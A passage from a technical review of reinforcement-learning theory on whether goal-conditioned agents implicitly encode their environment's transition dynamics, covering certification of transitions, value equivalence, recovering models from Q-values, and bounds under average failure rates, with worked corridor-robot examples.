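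Goals about hidden states, by contrast, do reveal the dynamics. If the robot in the dark has to bet on how often Right will move it from 3 to 4 in 20 attempts, its first press still depends on p. A robot with a low failure rate on these goals must encode the transition probabilities of an environment it cannot see. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that success depends on the robot's real positions, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has.

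The robot in the original proof walks deliberately back to position 3, but the dark robot cannot, so Cifuentes replaces the walk with random movement. Random movement helps in, for example, a pair of rooms that look identical but require different buttons to get out. A robot that always responds the same way to the same observation presses the same button in both rooms and never gets out, while a robot that presses buttons at random gets out with probability 1.

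The result does not explain how a blind robot could come to master such goals. It cannot learn p from its observations, so the information would have to come from elsewhere, such as feedback during training on whether it achieved its goals, or a designer who already knew the probabilities.

### Four tests for a goal family

These failures suggest four tests for whether a goal family can reveal an environment's dynamics. They concern final failure, commitment, coverage and resolution.

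Failure is final when the agent cannot make up for a wrong choice by retrying. The rotating robot shows that some form of final failure is necessary, since a family of goals that a single policy can master in every environment reveals nothing about the environment's dynamics. Deadlines and one-time Next sub-goals both make failure final, but neither is sufficient to reveal the dynamics, as the deadlines in the corridor show.

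Commitment means that the agent must choose between branches and that its actions mark the choice. A guarantee that covers every communicating environment needs at least some goals that refer to actions, because all the actions in an environment might do the same thing. The proof of Theorem 1 meets this requirement by marking two branches with the opening action, but there are other ways to meet it. The loop shows that even a choice between routes can give some information if the observer knows enough about the environment.

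Coverage is the share of state-action-outcome triples whose probabilities affect the best choice for at least one goal in the family. An entry in the world model can be recovered only if its triple is covered. If shifting some probability from one outcome of an action to another changes no best choice in the family, the observer cannot tell the original environment from the altered one. Goals about readings in the dark corridor can have final failures and branches marked by presses, but they do not cover the robot's movement because their odds do not depend on it.

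Resolution is how finely the goals separate nearby values of one probability, p. Suppose the rest of the environment is fixed and a perfect agent's choices change at K values of p. These values divide the range from 0 to 1 into K + 1 intervals, and the agent behaves identically throughout each one. The widest interval is at least 1/(K + 1) wide, so for some value of p the observer's estimate must be off by at least half that width. An error of at most 0.05 therefore requires K to be at least 9, and an error of at most 0.005 requires K to be at least 99.

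Greater depth is one way to add switching points, but wider goals can add them too. Consider a bet on nine attempts at Right from position 3, with the following branches:

- Press Right now, and then get one of 30 listed orders of three successes and six failures.
- Press Left now, and then get one of 70 listed orders of four successes and five failures.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and an agent chooses between two branches of a goal. The first requires nine attempts to produce one of 30 specified orders with three successes, and the second requires one of 70 specified orders with four. The branches have probabilities 30p³(1 − p)⁶ and 70p⁴(1 − p)⁵, so the second is better exactly when p is above 0.3. Replacing 30 and 70 with other whole numbers that add up to 100 moves this threshold to another hundredth. Nine attempts have 84 orders with three successes and 126 with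 four, which is enough for every hundredth up to 0.84, and similar choices between five and six successes cover the rest. A perfect agent's choices on goals of depth 19 would therefore reveal p to within 0.005, while Theorem 1 guarantees only 0.15 at that depth when p is 0.3.

However, these bets require an almost perfect agent. If p is 0.3, a robot that presses the wrong button on the bet that switches at 0.31 gives up less than 5% of its best chance. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 could answer all of these bets as if p were anywhere between 0.278 and 0.323. Adding more attempts would not narrow that range, because a given change in p shifts the odds between any two neighbouring counts by the same proportion. But counting goals compare whole tails of the distribution, so the range narrows as the attempts increase. How precisely a family of goals reveals p therefore depends on the agent's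 failure rate as well as on the goals.

The four tests together are sufficient for a perfect deterministic agent if the odds of each bet depend on only one transition probability. The agent's first action then shows whether that probability is above or below a switching point, and a set of such bets for each triple gives the whole model. An imperfect agent reveals as much only if the odds change quickly enough around each switching point that a wrong choice substantially lowers its chance of success.

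### Certifying one transition at a time

When coverage is incomplete, the policy reveals only part of the model. Lu and colleagues base their theory on this case. They start from the big-world hypothesis, which holds that there are far more possible long-term goals than any agent can explore, so an agent's abilities will always be uneven. For example, a web agent might understand the login page perfectly but misjudge how most other pages respond. A guarantee based on its worst goal would then give no useful information about the login page.

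A proposition about imperfect deterministic policies that look only at the current state supports this view. For any failure rate below 1, such a policy exceeds that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The proof takes a goal on which the policy falls short and requires the agent to achieve it repeatedly, returning to the starting state each time. If the policy's chance of success on one round is 90% of the best possible, its chance of succeeding on all 22 of 22 rounds is about 10% of the best possible (0.9²²).

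The proof assumes that the policy plays each round as it would play the single goal, but a goal-conditioned policy could behave differently when given the longer goal. The proposition doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the maximum depth, but it does raise a problem for the idea that ever deeper goals will yield an ever more accurate model. If an agent's shortfall compounds in this way, 1 − δ shrinks exponentially with depth, and the error bound eventually starts to grow.

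#### What the certificate checks

For each triple (s, a, s'), Lu and colleagues define the set of goals whose best achievable chance of success depends on no transition probability other than P(s' given s, a). This isolates one entry of the model, but not every goal in the set is informative. "Eventually press Right at position 3, then Next be at position 4" belongs to the set for that transition because its best chance of success is p, the transition's probability. But the best way to pursue it is the same whatever p is, so it doesn't reveal p. To get the information, Lu and colleagues select goals from the set that offer a bet between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n attempts.

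Their algorithm records the robot's first press on each of these bets, for r from 0 to n − 1. Suppose the robot's failure rate is at most δ. If it bets on r successes, then p is at most (r + 1)/(n + 1 − δ(n − r)). If it bets on r + 1, then p is at least (r + 1)(1 − δ)/(n + 1 − (r + 1)δ). The algorithm combines these limits into one range and certifies the transition if the true probability lies inside it.

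Suppose p is 0.3, n is 20 and δ is 0.1. A perfect robot prefers 6 successes to either 5 or 7. Its answers place p between 0.265 and 0.357, so the algorithm certifies the transition and estimates p as 6.5/21, or about 0.31. If a robot acted as if p were 0.6, its answers would give a lower limit of 0.545, and the algorithm would not certify the transition.

The algorithm therefore needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, before it can certify anything. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. They describe the procedure as an audit of the agent, not a method for discovering the environment's dynamics. Even for an audit, the error guarantee adds little when the true value is available, because the auditor can calculate the error directly. The certificate is also based only on opening presses, so it doesn't show that the robot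 can carry out the attempts.

For a certified transition with δ below one half, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The proof here works only if n is the number of attempts, not the goal depth. With 20 attempts, p = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.1, the new bound is 0.056, about half the 0.108 that Theorem 1 gives. For less reliable agents, Theorem 1 gives the tighter bound. At a failure rate of 0.3, its bound is 0.122 and the new one is 0.217. Theorem 1 is also tighter for long tests, after about 290 attempts at a failure rate of 0.1.

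#### Outside the certified set

Lu and colleagues also prove a theorem about goals on which the agent does badly. If the agent's shortfall exceeds γ on every goal in some set, and γ > δ, then one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy has a failure rate of at most δ on all those goals. This model must differ from the true dynamics at some transition by more than (γ − δ)V/((2 − δ)n), where V is the best achievable chance of success on a goal in the set. An observer who assumed the agent was competent and fitted a model to its behaviour would get that transition wrong.

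The guaranteed discrepancy is small, about 0.01 when γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, V = 1 and n = 20. The proof also considers only the first n steps of a trajectory, so it excludes, for example, counting goals that give the robot unlimited time to walk back.

This result applies to agents that fail, so it doesn't limit what a competent agent can reveal, although Lu and colleagues interpret it as showing that the 1/n term in their bound is the best possible. A perfect agent can reveal more, since its bets on listed orders locate p to within 0.005 using nine attempts, while their formula gives 0.05.

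#### What the experiments found

To test the certificate, Lu and colleagues trained ten agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent took 4,000 random steps, used them to estimate the transition probabilities, and planned with those estimates. The algorithm then checked 100 transitions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. The table shows the share that passed, for three failure rates and three numbers of attempts.

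| Failure rate allowed | 25 attempts | 100 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.05 | 35.7% | 18.0% | 13.0% |
| 0.15 | 53.5% | 40.2% | 35.0% |

Certified transitions had smaller errors, which fell as the number of attempts rose, while the errors of uncertified transitions stayed high. With 100 attempts and a failure rate of 0.01, the new bound was on average 0.0035 above the measured error, compared with 0.053 for the bound from Theorem 1. Part of this difference is an artefact of using the same n in both formulas, although n counts attempts in one and sub-goals in the other. This inflates the Theorem 1 bound by a factor of about 1.4.

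Results from a 100-state environment based on Atari games fit the theory less well. At a failure rate of 0.01, the mean error rose from 0.028 with 10 attempts to 0.053 with 100, where the formula allows an error of at most 0.008 for any certified transition. Either the reported average includes uncertified transitions, or the guarantee did not hold in this case. Lu and colleagues nevertheless present these results as support for their main claims.

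Another experiment used a maze with 625 cells, in which an agent planned its routes from estimates based on 30,000 random steps. A key and a door were at certified transitions, and a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed the test. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when it had to use the pen and paper, it walked into walls and got stuck in loops. This would be expected of an agent that plans with an explicit model, since it should go wrong where the model is wrong. The experiment therefore supports using the certificate to locate an agent's reliable knowledge, but it doesn't test whether agents without an explicit model encode the dynamics in the same way.

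Lu and colleagues make no claim about the transitions that fail. An agent may bet badly because it has the wrong probability or because it plans badly with the right one, and its choices alone do not distinguish these cases. Lu and colleagues recommend focusing training on bottlenecks, which are the few transitions that most successful routes pass through, and adding certified transitions one at a time. A robot trained this way on Right at position 3 would have to encode how often that press works, but it could still have no information about Left.

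## Recovering the dynamics from an agent's value estimates

Many reinforcement-learning agents estimate how good each available action is before choosing one, and these estimates can reveal transition probabilities that the choices do not. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the discounted return from taking an action in a state, for a given goal. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor, γ, for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 that arrives in three steps is worth γ³ now.

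Suppose the corridor robot is at position 4, earns a reward of 1 for reaching position 5, and has a discount factor of 0.9. It presses Right until it arrives. If Right works with probability p, the value V of pressing Right satisfies

V = 0.9 [p + (1 − p)V], which gives V = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The value is 0.878 if Right works 80% of the time and 0.818 if it works 50% of the time. Right is the best action in both cases, so an observer who sees only the robot's presses cannot tell which case holds. An observer who can read the value can solve the equation for p.

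With value estimates, a goal family no longer has to pass two of the four tests described earlier. It does not need commitment, because the robot never has to bet on an outcome. If both buttons do the same thing, the robot's choices reveal nothing for goals about positions, but the value of pressing either button still depends on p. Failure does not have to be final either. The robot can retry as often as it likes, but each retry reduces the reward by 10%. Without discounting, the value would be 1 for every p above zero. With weak discounting, such as γ = 0.99, the values for 80% and 50% are 0.988 and 0.980, so the observer needs much more accurate estimates to distinguish them.

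### One equation for each goal

The Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the states it may lead to, has the form

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s' given s, a) × M(s', g),

where the sum is over all possible next states s'. M(s', g) is the next-state value: what it is worth now, for goal g, to be in s' one step later. For the robot at position 4, the next-state value of position 5 is 0.9, and that of position 4 is 0.9 × 0.878 = 0.790. The equation is then 0.878 = 0.9p + 0.790(1 − p), and its solution is p = 0.8.

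An observer who knows the rewards, the discount factor, the policy and all the Q-values can calculate every next-state value, because the value of a state is the average Q-value of the actions the policy takes there. The transition probabilities are then the only unknowns, and each goal gives one linear equation in them. The probabilities for any state and action also add up to 1, which gives one more equation.

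Suppose the robot has a third button, Jump, that sends it forward, leaves it where it is, or throws it back, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the next-state values and the Q-value of Jump for each of three goals.

| Goal | Forward | Stay | Back | Q-value of Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.614 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

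From goal A, the observer learns only that the chance of going forward exceeds the chance of going back by 0.3, so the probabilities could be anything from (0.3, 0.7, 0) to (0.65, 0, 0.35). Goal B adds nothing, because each of its next-state values is 0.95 times the value for goal A, plus 0.025. Its Q-value is therefore 0.95 × 0.62 + 0.025 = 0.614, which the observer could have calculated from goal A's Q-value without knowing anything else about Jump. Under goal C, moving in either direction is worth 0.1 and staying is worth 0.9, so the Q-value gives the chance of staying as (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3. Together with goal A, this determines all three probabilities.

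For an observer of Q-values, the variety of a goal family is the number of linearly independent lists of next-state values in it, where no list is a weighted sum of the others and a constant list. Adding a hundred goals like B to A would not increase the variety.

Goals that are almost dependent magnify errors in the agent's value estimates. Suppose the value of staying under goal B were 0.51 instead of 0.5. Goals A and B would now determine the probabilities, but only through that difference of 0.01. If the agent estimated the Q-value for B as 0.619 instead of the correct 0.617, the observer would calculate probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, which raises the estimated chance of staying from 0.3 to 0.5. The same error of 0.002 in the Q-value for goal C would raise it only to 0.3025, a change 80 times smaller.

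The five goals of reaching each position in the corridor are linearly independent. When Right and Left both work 80% of the time, each extra position between the robot and its target multiplies the value by 0.878. The Q-values for these five goals therefore determine the whole table of 50 transition probabilities, although the robot's choices on the same goals show only which way each button moves it. However, even if the next-state values are exact, the total error in the five probabilities for one state and action can be up to 17 times the total error in the five Q-values, or up to 161 times with a discount factor of 0.99.

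### Models that are right only where it matters

The same linear algebra appeared earlier in research with the opposite aim. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) wanted agents to learn simpler models that leave out whatever planning does not need. They call two models value equivalent, for a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state, if one step of the Bellman calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in the sets. An agent that uses only those policies and functions has no reason to prefer one model to the other. For instance, if it only computes the values in row A of the table, a model in which Jump moves the robot forward with probability 0.3 and leaves it in place with probability 0.7 works as well as the true model.

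Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of adequate models shrinks or stays the same as the sets of policies and functions expand. Adding a linear combination of existing functions has no effect. They also bound how much freedom remains when the rewards are known. The corridor's transition table has 40 free numbers, four for each of its ten state-action pairs. If the policies cover both buttons in every position, k functions that are linearly independent of one another and of a constant function leave at most 40 − 10k of those numbers free, so four such functions leave only the true table.

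They regard that last stage as a loss, since a model that is exactly right about everything wastes an agent's limited memory. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), restricts the functions to ones that an agent would compute. It requires only that the model assign the correct value function to each policy in a set, for a single reward. Even if the set includes every possible policy, several false models can meet this requirement. All of them are good enough for planning, because any policy that is optimal in one of these models is also optimal in the real environment. For example, if a lamp in the corridor affects neither movement nor reward, and the policies ignore it, the model may have it blink in any pattern.

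The goal-variety assumption matters here because an agent with one reward can plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about its environment. Grimm and colleagues argue that this is roughly what MuZero does, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. They show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the error in value equivalence. A model has to be accurate about the dynamics only when the rewards vary enough to penalise every false model.

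### How many goals are enough

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) ask when a model-free agent's goals are varied enough that only one model of the environment fits its Q-values. Richens, who led the work on Theorem 1, is a co-author. The observer knows the agent's Q-values, policy, rewards and discount factor. The goals are reward functions that depend only on the state the agent reaches, so they need no markers, sequences or bets.

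Varying anything other than the reward does not generally help recover the dynamics. Suppose an action leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.1 and otherwise sends it to one of three rooms, each with probability 0.3. The agent can never leave these rooms, which give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 at every step. Changing the three probabilities to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 leaves the expected reward the same, so it changes no Q-value, whatever the agent's policy or discount factor. Letcher and colleagues prove that with four or more states there are environments where this happens whichever single reward is used. In the example, adding a second goal with a reward only in the 0.5 room would make the Q-values differ.

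The number of goals needed depends on how random the environment is. The table gives the conditions for finite environments. In the table, "almost any" excludes only finely tuned rewards.

| What the observer knows about the environment | Goals that suffice, for almost any rewards | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has one certain outcome | 1 | 1, if the buttons never fail |
| Each action has at most N outcomes, and the observer knows which | N − 1 | 1 |
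| Each action has at most N outcomes, and the observer does not know which | 2N − 1 | 3 |
| Nothing | Number of states | 5 |

A single goal can be enough in a deterministic environment because each action leads to one state, and the action's Q-value equals that state's next-state value. An observer can therefore identify the state by its value, unless another state has the same value, as often happens with ordinary goals. If the buttons in the corridor never fail and the target is position 3, positions 1 and 5 are equally far from it, so an observer cannot tell which of them Left leads to from position 2. If the target is position 5, all the values differ. Adding a small random amount to the reward for each state almost surely removes such ties.

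For the last row of the table, the rewards can also be the familiar ones, with one target for each state. Letcher and colleagues prove that the values for these goals determine the dynamics except for particular combinations of policy and discount factor γ. If the environment, the policies and a set of rewards that span the states are fixed, the exceptions are finitely many discount factors. One of their examples has three states and fails only when γ is 1/√2, about 0.707.

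All of this assumes exact Q-values. If the agent's estimates for each state and action differ from the true values by at most ε, added up over all the goals, Letcher and colleagues show that the total error in the recovered probabilities is at most

‖M⁺‖ (1 + γm) ε,

where m is the number of actions and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of next-state values, the operation that solves the equations. Its size ‖M⁺‖ is large when the goals are nearly dependent. In deterministic environments, small errors do no harm at all, because the observer only has to find the closest matching state. By their proof, the match is certain to be correct if ε is below Δ / (2(1 + γm)), where Δ is the smallest gap between the values of any two states. (The theorem as stated puts 1 + γm in the numerator by mistake.) For the corridor with reliable buttons, a target at position 5 and a discount factor of 0.9,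 every transition comes out exactly right as long as no Q-value is off by more than about 0.0117.

#### Coverage in continuous environments

A car's position on a track can take infinitely many values, so an agent cannot have one goal for each state. In such environments, the conditions for recovering the dynamics mostly concern the region that the goals cover. Suppose each goal is to get within distance σ of a target g, and the episode ends on arrival. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment these goals determine the dynamics if the targets cover the whole state space and a margin of width σ around it.

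For any two states, the proof finds a goal that separates them. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the observer needs to know whether an action takes the car to 0.50 or 0.52. If the target is 0.41, its region ends at 0.51, between the two states. A car at 0.50 has already arrived, while a car at 0.52 needs at least one more step, so the reward is worth strictly more from 0.50. The closer together the states are, the more precisely the target has to be placed for the edge of its region to fall between them, which is why the proof uses targets everywhere.

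With smoother rewards, the targets can cover much less of the space. If the reward falls off around the target in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve, targets in any small region suffice, even in random environments, provided the agent follows the same policy whatever its goal. The value is then such a smooth function of the target's position that its values in one region determine it everywhere. In deterministic environments with d dimensions, 2d + 1 targets are enough in almost any arrangement, if the value function is equally smooth and the agent again uses one policy for all goals. Another theorem allows the policy to depend on the goal and still uses finitely many targets, but Letcher and colleagues call the construction impractical because the number of targets grows exponentially with d.

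They leave one case open, that of a random, continuous environment in which the agent acts differently for different goals. A robot arm with imperfect motors is an example.

### Extracting models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues introduce P-learning to extract a model in practice. P-learning keeps the agent's values fixed and adjusts a candidate model until the Bellman equation holds as closely as possible, whereas Q-learning, a standard model-free method, adjusts the values to fit the transitions the agent experiences. P-learning needs no further data from the environment. If there are too few goals to determine a unique model, it still returns one, but the parts the goals don't determine depend on the initial guess.

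#### Four rooms

Their experiments in a finite environment used a grid of 68 cells, divided into four rooms, with four actions. They trained agents on different numbers of goals, extracted a model from each one, and computed the best policy inside that model for two new goals. These goals also had unsafe cells that ended the episode without a reward. The theory predicts how many goals the agent should need in each version of the grid:

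- *Deterministic.* One goal gave a model with no errors, as the theory predicts. This goal included a random amount in the reward for every cell, to prevent ties, so it was unlike an ordinary instruction to reach one cell.
- *Windy.* The agent moved in the chosen direction half the time and otherwise veered to one side. With four goals, policies computed in the extracted model came within about 1% of the best possible return. Here the observer assumed that every move ended in the same cell or a neighbouring one, which left five possible outcomes, so four goals is exactly the number in the theorem.
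- *Teleporting.* Four cells sent the agent to a random cell in the opposite room. With 20 goals, policies came within about 0.1% of the best return, although the general theorem asks for 68.

The teleporting result is less surprising than the gap between 20 and 68 suggests. Transitions were random in only four of the 68 cells, and the extraction required probabilities to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out many alternatives when a move is deterministic. One of the two test goals also treated all four teleporting cells as unsafe, so the best policy for it avoided them wherever they led. A near-perfect return on that goal is therefore little evidence that the model had the teleporting probabilities right.

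#### A robot arm

The result with the widest implications comes from Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip to one of four targets, each one unit from the centre, and extracted a model of the joints' angles and velocities. They used value iteration, a planning method, inside the model to compute policies for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as the training targets, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint velocities. The policies were close to optimal for all three goals, even though no training reward depended on velocity.

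Velocity is recoverable because it affects where the arm goes next, and so how soon the fingertip can reach a target. For each state and action, the model has four unknowns (the next state's two angles and two velocities), and the four goals supply four equations. These equations can have many solutions, but there may be only one close to the current state. The extraction method favoured nearby solutions, because the model consisted of the current state plus a learned correction that started close to zero. Assuming that the next state is close to the current one is reasonable for a physical arm over a short time step, but it would be a poor assumption for an environment with sudden jumps, such as a web page that loads after a click.

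The agent's Q-values were far from correct, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.00012 for the extracted model. Under the usual normalisation, predicting the mean everywhere would score 1. The theorems do not explain how such poor values gave such a good model, because their bounds are useful only for small errors. For example, one version for finite environments, with a target for each state and the same policy for all goals, requires ε to be below one half. With 68 targets, that means an average error below 0.0074 per goal, on values that could reach 100 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99.

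A possible explanation is that P-learning needs values that are consistent with one another, even if they are not correct. Away from the target, the Bellman equation for an action with one certain outcome sets the action's value equal to γ times the value of the next state. If an agent underestimated all its values by 40%, both sides of the equation would shrink equally, so the solution would not change. Other kinds of error do affect the solution. If the corridor robot at position 4 valued pressing Right at 0.80 instead of 0.878, the observer would conclude that Right works only 44% of the time.

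#### A car on a hill

MountainCar is a simpler environment with only two variables, position and velocity, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The model extracted from an agent trained on four target positions had a normalised error of 0.0067. Letcher and colleagues do not report the error of a model in which the car never moves, which would give a baseline for comparison. The car moves at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 long, so for states spread evenly over the whole range, such a model would have a mean squared error in position of about 0.0016, or 0.006 of the variance of position. If the normalisation divides by the variance, the extracted model scored no better. The planning tests are stronger evidence, because a model in which the car stands still can't be used to plan a climb. Letcher and colleagues report that planning in the extracted model also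 transferred to new goals in MountainCar, such as reaching a given speed or climbing without exceeding one.

They also trained a second agent on four target velocities instead of positions. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, which the researchers present as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. However, the two models also shared their largest errors, and both came from the same extraction procedure, whose starting guess and smooth network could have pulled them towards the same wrong answer. Extracting a model from an untrained agent would help to separate the agents' contribution from the procedure's.

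#### What the experiments varied

In Reacher, Letcher and colleagues also compared 42 network sizes, with ten agents of each size. Agents that earned higher returns on the training goals gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This fits the idea that competence requires knowledge of the dynamics. But all the agents trained on the same four goals, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of goal variety. Only the four-rooms experiments varied the number of goals, and in those the random versions of the grid needed more goals.

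It is also unclear whether the agents trained on only four goals. They used hindsight experience replay, which in its usual form treats a position the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Unless the experiments limited this to the original four targets, the agents practised on many more. The extraction still used only four sets of Q-values, but the network that produced them may have been accurate because it had trained on the other goals.

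### Unique models and accurate ones

Letcher and colleagues also prove that, with at least as many goals as states, almost any set of Q-values determines a single best-fitting model, even the Q-values of an agent that has barely begun to train. The model might be nonsense, and might even contain negative "probabilities", so having an implicit world model in this sense is not much of an achievement. Linear independence of the goals makes the model unique, but only accurate Q-values can guarantee that it resembles the environment. In Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues, the limit on the failure rate provides that guarantee.

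Recovering the dynamics also requires accurate value estimates for actions that the agent never takes. To show that some error is unavoidable, Letcher and colleagues construct two environments that differ only in the effect of one such action. The agent would behave the same way in both, and only its Q-value for that action would differ. An agent can master all its goals with badly wrong estimates for the actions it rejects, since it only needs to rank them below the actions it takes. In the corridor, a robot with the target 5 might value Left at position 4 at 0.1 or at 0.6 and perform equally well, but an observer would draw very different conclusions about what Left does.

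The approach therefore applies only to agents that learn Q-values and whose internals an observer can read. Letcher and colleagues also exclude partially observed environments, and they have not tested P-learning on very large finite environments.

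## What changes when good performance is only average over goals

Theorem 1's guarantee depends on how an agent performs on its worst goal, but people who test agents usually report an average. An agent that always fails even one achievable goal loses the guarantee. Richens and colleagues accept that a realistic agent could be excellent at some goals of a given depth and very bad at others.

Lu and colleagues deal with such agents by certifying one transition at a time. Another approach keeps the whole goal family and limits only the average failure rate, with each goal weighted by how often it comes up. What we can infer about the agent's model from this average then depends on which goals come up most often.

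### One wrong belief, several scores

Suppose Right works at position 3 with probability 0.8, but the robot behaves as if the probability were 0.6. An observer gives it the counting goals for ten attempts, one for each threshold k from 0 to 10. For each goal, the robot bets on either at most k successes or more than k, then makes the attempts competently.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better bet | Robot's bet | Failure rate |
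|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Below 0.01 | Above 0.99 | More | More | 0 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.967 | More | More | 0 |
| 6 | 0.121 | 0.879 | More | At most | 0.86 |
| 7 | 0.322 | 0.678 | More | At most | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.624 | 0.376 | At most | At most | 0 |
| 9 | 0.893 | 0.107 | At most | At most | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | At most | At most | 0 |

The robot bets wrongly only at thresholds 6 and 7, so its average failure rate over the eleven goals is 0.13. It succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 91% for a perfect robot.

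Other weights give the same robot very different scores, even though its belief is still off by 0.2. At six of the thresholds (0 to 4, and 10), the better bet succeeds more than 99% of the time. If these easy thresholds carry 90% of the weight and the other five share the rest, the average failure rate falls to 0.03, and if they carry all of it, the rate is 0. If the weight is split equally among thresholds 6 to 9, the four closest to the correct switch, the average rises to 0.35.

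If the goals are too coarse to reveal an error, no choice of weights will reveal it. A robot that acted as though the probability were 0.75 would switch at 8, as a perfect robot does, so its average failure rate would be 0 under any weighting.

The formula in Theorem 1 also requires the worst failure rate, so using an average is a mistake. With this robot's average failure rate of 0.13 and ten attempts, the formula allows an error of at most 0.14. But the robot first bets on "at most" at threshold 6, which gives an estimate of 0.6 and an error of 0.2, above that limit. With its worst failure rate, 0.86, the formula allows an error of up to 0.34.

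Longer tests reveal the error in the robot's belief under a worst-case limit on failure, but not under an average limit. With 100 attempts, the robot bets wrongly at the 20 thresholds from 60 to 79. At threshold 60 its chance of success is practically zero, so its worst failure rate is close to 1, but its average failure rate over the 101 thresholds is 0.175. As the number of attempts grows, the average approaches 0.2, the size of the error in its belief.

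### Margins and wrong bets

Nayebi turns this relation between average failure and error into a theorem. He starts with a single bet between two branches whose probabilities add up to 1. The margin of the bet, μ, is the distance between either probability and one half. If the agent picks the worse branch with probability w, and then does as well as possible on the branch it picked, its failure rate on the bet is

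w × 4μ / (1 + 2μ).

At threshold 7 in the example, the margin is 0.178 and w is 1, so the failure rate is 0.52, as in the table. On a bet with a margin of 0.01, always choosing the worse branch reduces the chance of success by only 4% relative to the best possible. A low failure rate therefore rules out wrong choices on bets with wide margins but gives almost no information about choices on nearly even bets. Cifuentes derives the same relation for randomised agents, but he limits the failure rate on every goal, so he doesn't need to consider how the goals are weighted.

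Nayebi's first theorem covers fully observed environments and agents that may choose at random. It limits the average failure rate, δ̄, over all the counting goals for m attempts, with equal weight on every state-action-outcome triple and every threshold from 0 to m. The estimate of each transition probability comes from the agent's betting probabilities added up over the thresholds, as described earlier. For any cut-off margin μ between 0 and one half, the error averaged over all triples is at most

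2√[(1 + 2μ)/(1 − 2μ)] × (mean of √[P(1 − P)/m]) + δ̄(1 + 2μ)/(4μ) + a term of order 1/m.

With a cut-off of 0.3, the two factors are 4 and 4/3.

The proof splits the thresholds by whether their margin is below the cut-off. Below it, the failure rate barely constrains the agent, so the proof assumes that the agent always bets wrongly. These thresholds lie near the median, and their number grows only as √m, so their share of the total shrinks as m grows. For the other thresholds, the formula for a single bet limits the probability of a wrong choice.

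The middle term does not shrink as the goals get deeper. In Theorem 1, any failure rate below 1 leads to an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough. When only the average failure rate is bounded, the best guarantee for very deep goals is an error of about δ̄. No better guarantee is possible, because the robot that mistakes 0.8 for 0.6 has an error of 0.2 and an average failure rate that approaches 0.2.

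#### Averaging over transitions as well

The theorem also averages the error over transitions, so any particular entry in the model can still be badly wrong. The corridor has 50 triples, which makes 550 bets of ten attempts each. Suppose the robot is wrong only about Right at position 3. This affects two triples, moving to 4 and staying at 3, and the average failure rate over all 550 bets is 0.005. Betting wrongly at every threshold for one triple would add at most 0.02 to the average.

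With equal weights, many of the tests also concern transitions that cannot happen. Of the corridor's 50 triples, 32 are impossible, such as moving from 1 to 5 in one step, and a robot that always bets on "at most k" for them is always right. A robot that knows the corridor's layout but believes that the buttons never fail misjudges the probabilities of 16 of the 18 possible transitions by 0.2, yet its average failure rate over the 550 bets is 0.037. In larger environments, where each action leads to only a few of the many states, impossible transitions get an even larger share of the weight.

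Nayebi points out that his bound does not depend on the size of the goal family, since it needs only a low average failure rate on the counting goals. But a low average over a broader set of goals may not ensure this. Suppose counting goals make up 1% of a test, and the agent's average failure rate on the whole test is 0.05. The agent could fail every counting goal, because that would add only 0.01 to the overall average. In general, if counting goals carry a share ε of the weight, an overall average of δ̄ guarantees only that their own average is at most δ̄/ε.

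### When the agent sees only part of the state

For environments that the agent observes only partly, Nayebi uses bets about future observations instead of goals based on counting. A test specifies a sequence of actions and a set of possible results. The agent reports whether it expects the result to be in the set, and the environment then carries out the actions, unaffected by the report. The best report depends on the probability that the result is in the set, given everything the agent has observed so far. The margin is again that probability's distance from one half.

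His condition on the test distribution requires that, for some margin, a fixed share of the weight falls on tests where the event is more likely than not by at least that margin, and a fixed share on tests where it is less likely than not by at least that margin. Wide margins are necessary because every answer does about equally well on near-even bets. Both kinds of test are necessary because an agent that always gives the same answer would otherwise score well. For example, if the event almost never happens, always answering "no" gives a low average failure rate without requiring any predictions.

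Given an average failure rate of δ̄, Nayebi proves that on tests with a margin of at least μ, the agent's average probability of choosing the wrong answer is at most

δ̄(1 + 2μ) / (4μq),

where q is the share of the weight on those tests. Suppose δ̄ is 0.02 and μ is 0.25. If half the weight falls on tests with at least that margin, the agent answers them wrongly at most 6% of the time. If only 3% of the weight does, the limit is 100%, so the agent could be wrong on all of them.

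#### Right answers without the right probabilities

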